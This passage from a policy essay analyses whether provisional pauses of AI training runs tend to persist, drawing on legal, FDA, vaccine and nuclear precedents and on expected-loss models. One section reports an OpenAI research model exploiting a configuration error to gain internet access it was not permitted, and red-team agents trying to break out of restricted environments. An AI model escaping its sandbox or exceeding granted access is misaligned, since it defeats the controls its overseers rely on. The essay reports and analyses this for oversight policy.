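Lynch worries mainly about refusals. If a judge refuses an injunction and irreparable harm follows, the judge has a strong motive to believe the refusal was right. The equivalent for AI is an authority that lets a run continue after an alarm and then has to assess signs that the run has done harm. A mistaken pause is more like mistakenly granting an injunction. But Lynch also says that lock-in is strongest when the first decision used up resources that nobody can recover, and the chip time lost in a two-week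 pause certainly can't be recovered.

In *Preliminary Injunctions, Settlement, and Error-Locking*, Kim finds a similar asymmetry for a different reason. In his model, a plaintiff who wins an injunction is less willing to settle, so the case goes to trial and the court can correct a mistaken grant. A plaintiff who is denied one tends to settle on poor terms, which makes a mistaken refusal permanent.

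This is reassuring about pauses only if the second hearing takes place. Cogdill (2024) reports that trials resolve only about 1% of civil cases filed in American federal courts, and quotes an appeals court as saying that a preliminary ruling can "as a practical matter, determine the outcome of a case". The confirmatory review of a pause corresponds to the trial, so an authority with no duty to complete that review could leave a mistaken pause in place.

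Lynch's remedy happens to support acting on weaker evidence. He would let judges grant an injunction when the case raises only "serious questions", so that they commit themselves to less. An authority that announces that a run is dangerous has to retract that claim to lift the pause. If it says only that there is an 8% chance of danger and that it needs two weeks to check, it can lift the pause without admitting a mistake.

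### Blame for disasters but not for lost benefits

In 1974, FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained that he could not find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing it for approving one were too frequent to count. Patients harmed by a drug know whom to blame, but those who die for lack of an unapproved drug usually don't know it existed.

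An official who fears blame can judge the evidence correctly and still keep a pause in force. Suppose the official feels the whole loss from a disaster, 1,000 units, but only a tenth of the loss from halting a safe run, or 10 units. The official then prefers a lasting halt whenever the probability of danger exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1%. A clean review in the worked example leaves a 2% probability of danger, so this official would keep the run stopped, although the authority's own threshold is 9.1%. Training reviewers to avoid bias would not change this decision, because the official has made no error of reasoning.

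Sticking with a decision can also improve a person's reputation. *Staying the Course*, by Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, reports three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants. Observers placed more trust in people who stuck with a course of action despite poor prospects, and entrusted them with 29% more money. Regulators may not benefit in the same way, since the public could see a prolonged pause as stubborn or political.

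The comparison with drugs also overstates the problem. The main victim of a mistaken AI pause is a company with billions of dollars at stake, and it will know exactly what it is losing. It can lobby, sue and talk to reporters, and its government may support it. Officials could therefore face more blame for keeping a pause than Schmidt did for delaying a drug, although most of that blame would come from people with an obvious interest in the outcome.

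### What persistence does to the evidence threshold

Let q be the probability that a pause stays in force after the review finds no danger. Assume first that such a pause becomes permanent and that q is the same for safe and dangerous runs. The share of safe runs halted permanently then rises from f to f + (1 − f)q, and the share of dangerous runs halted permanently rises from s to s + (1 − s)q. The pause formula still applies with these new values.

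| q | Dangerous runs halted | Safe runs halted | Pausing beats continuing above | Pausing beats investigating during training above (r = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 19% | 2.5% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 37% | 4.3% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 55% | 6.0% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 9.3% | 28% |

When q is 1, the provisional pause is a lasting halt. Its threshold is slightly above the original 9.1% because the authority also spends 2 units on a review that it ignores. At lower values of q, the one benefit of persistence is that it stops some of the dangerous runs that the review missed, but it stops many more safe ones.

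If the only alternative is to continue without a review, the argument holds even when premise 4 fails quite often. At the worked example's 8.3% probability of danger, pausing is better than continuing until q reaches about 84%.

For pausing to be better than investigating while training continues, q must be far lower. With r at 5%, pausing is better at 8.3% only if q is below about 2%, because the pause's advantage was only 1.3 units to begin with and each mistaken lasting halt of a safe run loses 100. An authority would therefore have to be almost perfectly reliable about lifting pauses, or have a stronger reason to stop the run.

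This may understate the value of pausing, because an authority that has allowed training to continue may also be reluctant to admit that it should have stopped the run. If it ignores 10% of findings of danger, and an authority that pauses ignores 10% of findings of no danger, the expected losses are almost equal, at 34.6 units for investigating while training continues and 34.4 for pausing. The comparison therefore depends on which bias is stronger, and nobody has measured either in an AI authority.

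Lifting a pause late does much less harm than never lifting it. If half of all cleared runs stay paused for ten extra weeks, losing 1 unit a week, and then resume, the threshold for pausing rather than continuing rises only to 2.0%, compared with 6.0% if the same runs never resume. The objection to premise 4 is therefore strongest when a pause has no final date, because an overrun can then continue indefinitely.

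### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021, American health agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Of more than 6.8 million people vaccinated, six women aged 18 to 48 had developed a rare kind of blood clot in the brain and a low platelet count. An outside committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) met the next day but decided it had too little information to vote.

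By the committee's second meeting, on 23 April, the agencies knew of 15 cases of clotting with low platelets among almost 8 million people. All the patients were women, 13 of them were under 50, and three had died. CDC analysts estimated that resuming vaccination for all adults would prevent 600 to 1,400 Covid deaths over six months and cause 26 to 45 cases of clotting. The committee voted 10 to 4 to resume, with one abstention. The agencies lifted the ten-day pause that day and added a warning for women under 50.

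The agencies that ordered this pause lifted it even though the review had confirmed the danger. They weighed the danger against the benefits and chose a response milder than a ban. The pause also gave them time to tell doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make this condition worse.

The case is a favorable one for premise 4, though. Hundreds of Americans were dying of Covid every day, so the harm from delay was visible and easy to count, and the reviewers knew how many people had received the vaccine. An AI authority would have neither advantage. The agencies also kept monitoring the vaccine after lifting the pause, and in May 2022, after 60 confirmed cases of the clotting disorder, including nine deaths, the FDA restricted it mainly to adults who could not or would not take another Covid vaccine.

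The pause clearly damaged the Johnson & Johnson vaccine's reputation, but its effect on confidence in vaccination generally is disputed. In YouGov's polling for *The Economist*, the share of Americans who considered the Johnson & Johnson vaccine safe fell from 52% to 37% within days. Critics also blamed the pause for a wider fall in vaccination, because the number of doses given each day peaked at about the same time and then dropped sharply. But most of the people keenest to be vaccinated had already had the chance by then, and in a KFF poll that month about two thirds of adults were still confident that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were safe. A pause could likewise damage an AI model's reputation even after its run resumed, which would add to c even if the authority lifted every pause on time.

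### OpenAI's second stop

In September 2026, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The company stopped training its most capable models for the second time in three months. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, concludes that the security measures OpenAI announced on 18 August, after its earlier two-week pause, were insufficient.

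OpenAI made resuming conditional on first confirming that it had closed the gap and then doing more red-teaming, which means attacking its own system to look for weaknesses. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the incident according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

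OpenAI seems to have resumed too early after the first pause, before its safeguards were good enough. There is no sign that it was unable to lift its own pause. A longer pause in August might not have helped if the company had spent the extra weeks adding safeguards without attacking them as hard as it did in September. A company should therefore resume only once testing shows that its repairs work.

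Resuming too soon can do about as much harm as never resuming. At an 8.3% probability of danger, the expected loss is 45 units if an authority ignores 30% of findings of danger, and 48 units if it ignores 30% of findings of no danger. Remedies that push an authority to lift pauses can therefore easily make it lift them too soon.

OpenAI's record is weak evidence of how an international body would behave. A company that pauses itself loses money every day and can end the pause on its own, so its incentives favor a short pause. An international body loses nothing while the chips are idle, and it would share the blame for a disaster. Some of its members may even gain if a rival country's developer stays paused longer than planned. Psychology aside, these incentives make such a body more likely than OpenAI was to keep a pause in place.

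Outside checks would help against both errors. In a separate review earlier in 2026, the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. BNN Bloomberg reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. An authority that relied on a developer's unverified word would learn little more than that the developer wanted to resume.

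### Whether a pause could become indefinite

Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, goes furthest in warning that a pause could persist. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal limits that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. This could happen, for example, if governments ordered a temporary pause and kept extending it.

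His main reason is that nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe, particularly if it might hide its intentions from its examiners. He doubts that developers could provide such proof within decades if governments required it before lifting a pause. He adds that governments might be afraid to end a long pause because of the sudden progress that would follow. People who oppose AI for other reasons, such as lost jobs, could also take over the campaign to keep the pause.

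Barnett gives the example of Germany, whose government ordered its oldest nuclear reactors to shut down for three months after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. That May, the country's reactor safety commission reported that German plants had better protection against floods and power failures than Fukushima, although some older ones were poorly protected against aircraft crashes. The reactors never restarted, because parliament voted that summer to phase out nuclear power. A court ruled in 2013 that the order closing one of the plants, Biblis, had been unlawful, but by then the plant had lost its license to operate.

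This is a troubling precedent, since the review found no urgent danger of the kind that prompted the pause. But neither anchoring nor commitment explains it well. German governments had argued about leaving nuclear power for more than a decade, and a 2002 law had already set out a phase-out, which the government delayed only months before the accident. The pause gave politicians an occasion to settle that argument. Similarly, a pause in AI training is most likely to become permanent where much of the public already wants training to stop.

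Other moratoriums did end. Barnett lists the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA research and the 2014 American pause in funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous. He says both were lifted quickly, but the second lasted more than three years. He counts the 1958 halt to nuclear tests among the moratoriums that became permanent, but the Soviet Union ended it by resuming tests in 1961, two years before a treaty banned tests above ground. A few chosen cases can't show how often moratoriums are lifted, and most of these had no alarm about a specific project, no set review and no expiry date.

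Barnett's 10% to 50% also can't simply replace q, because it describes restrictions on the whole field. His point about proof is more relevant to a single run. Suppose reviewers must prove a run safe before it can resume, and they clear only 10% of safe runs and 2% of dangerous ones. The threshold for pausing rather than continuing is then 8.6%, barely lower than the threshold for a lasting halt. An authority that wants to pause runs on weak evidence of danger also has to let them resume on weak evidence of safety. In the worked example, that means resuming a run that still has a 2% chance of being dangerous.

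### Giving the second decision to different people

If people stay committed to a decision because they made it, the obvious remedy is to have someone else make the next one. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested this in a working organization and found conditional support. Some evidence from outside experiments comes from Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), who followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks recognized and wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. New managers may also write off loans so that their predecessors take the blame, so the increase may not be purely a correction of bias.

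A new decision-maker has to be separate from the first. In *Vicarious entrapment*, Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) studied successors who feel connected to the original decision-maker. The Kellogg School of Management (2009), in its account of this research, reports that such successors can also stick with a failing choice, and that a completely unrelated outsider does better. A second panel from the same agency, under the same head, would probably not be separate enough.

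Even an outsider may favor the pause from the start. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) reports two experiments in which people who had made the first choice persisted with it because they preferred it, and people who preferred it without having made it persisted just as much. An authority would therefore gain very little by replacing its reviewers with outsiders who all believed that AI was extremely dangerous. The replacement panel needs members with different views about how common dangerous runs are.

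Changing the panel also has drawbacks. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment by Brüggen and Luft in which subordinates asked their superiors to fund projects. When the superiors changed, subordinates understated project costs by over 40% more than when the same superiors stayed. A developer might give a more flattering account to a panel that hadn't seen its earlier claims. New reviewers also need time to learn the system, which is a serious problem in a two-week pause.

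An authority could reduce both drawbacks by appointing the second panel on the first day and giving it the developer's original statements. To limit anchoring, it could also withhold the first panel's estimate until the second had studied the raw results. A small study of fingerprint examiners shows why this might matter. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, and said that the pair came from a notorious mistaken match. Only one of the five still called it a match. Five people are too few to establish a rate, but four of these experts changed their own earlier judgments of the same prints.

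### Criteria for lifting the pause

Writing the criteria for lifting a pause before the review begins makes it harder for officials to demand more proof once they have seen the results. There is little experimental support for this. In 1992, Simonson and Staw reported that people persisted less with a losing choice if they had set a minimum target in advance, or if they expected others to judge how they decided rather than how things turned out. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a 2021 study in which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues failed to replicate the second result, even after strengthening the treatment in a second experiment.

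Written criteria are useful even if they have no psychological effect, because a developer or a court can check whether the authority followed them. They also protect a nervous official, who can point to a rule if a disaster follows the lifting of a pause. The criteria need to specify the tests, the results that would justify resuming, and what happens if the tests are inconclusive, none of which "until it is safe" does.

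Criteria fixed on the first day of a pause may miss a danger that reviewers discover later. The authority should be able to add a test for that danger, as long as it explains the new evidence. If it can add tests without new evidence, the original criteria will provide little protection.

### A fresh burden of proof for any extension

An open-ended pause continues until reviewers decide to lift it, while a pause with a fixed end date lapses unless they decide to extend it. This matters because people tend to stay with whatever is already in place. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues repeated four scenarios from the 1988 study that first demonstrated this tendency and found strong support for it in three. An official who is afraid to look responsible for restarting a run may also find it easier to let a deadline pass than to sign an order.

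The lapse achieves little if officials can renew the pause by citing the original alarm again. To extend it, the authority should have to show, with evidence from the review, that the probability of danger is now above the threshold for a lasting halt. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this, since it allows a second provisional order only if the facts are materially different. A single short extension to finish a specific test already under way seems a reasonable exception.

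Deadlines can also cause mistakes. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) estimated that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a legal deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. The estimate was very imprecise, and FDA staff disputed the data behind it, but it is plausible that hurried reviewers miss safety problems.

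A fresh burden of proof can be worthwhile even if it causes some of these mistakes. Suppose it cuts q from 30% to 5%, but the authority also releases 10% of the runs that its review found dangerous. At an 8.3% probability of danger, the expected loss falls from 48 units to 37. The fresh burden would raise the expected loss only if the authority released more than about 29% of those runs.

In an international body, the burden of proof also depends on who votes. If extending a pause requires every member's consent, the country whose training run was paused can end even a justified pause, while if lifting it requires every member's consent, a rival can prolong it indefinitely. Excluding both countries from the vote would avoid this, but the United States and China are unlikely to let other countries decide on their most valuable training runs. They might more easily accept a technical panel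 that both had approved before the first alarm, with the pause lapsing automatically if the panel could not agree.
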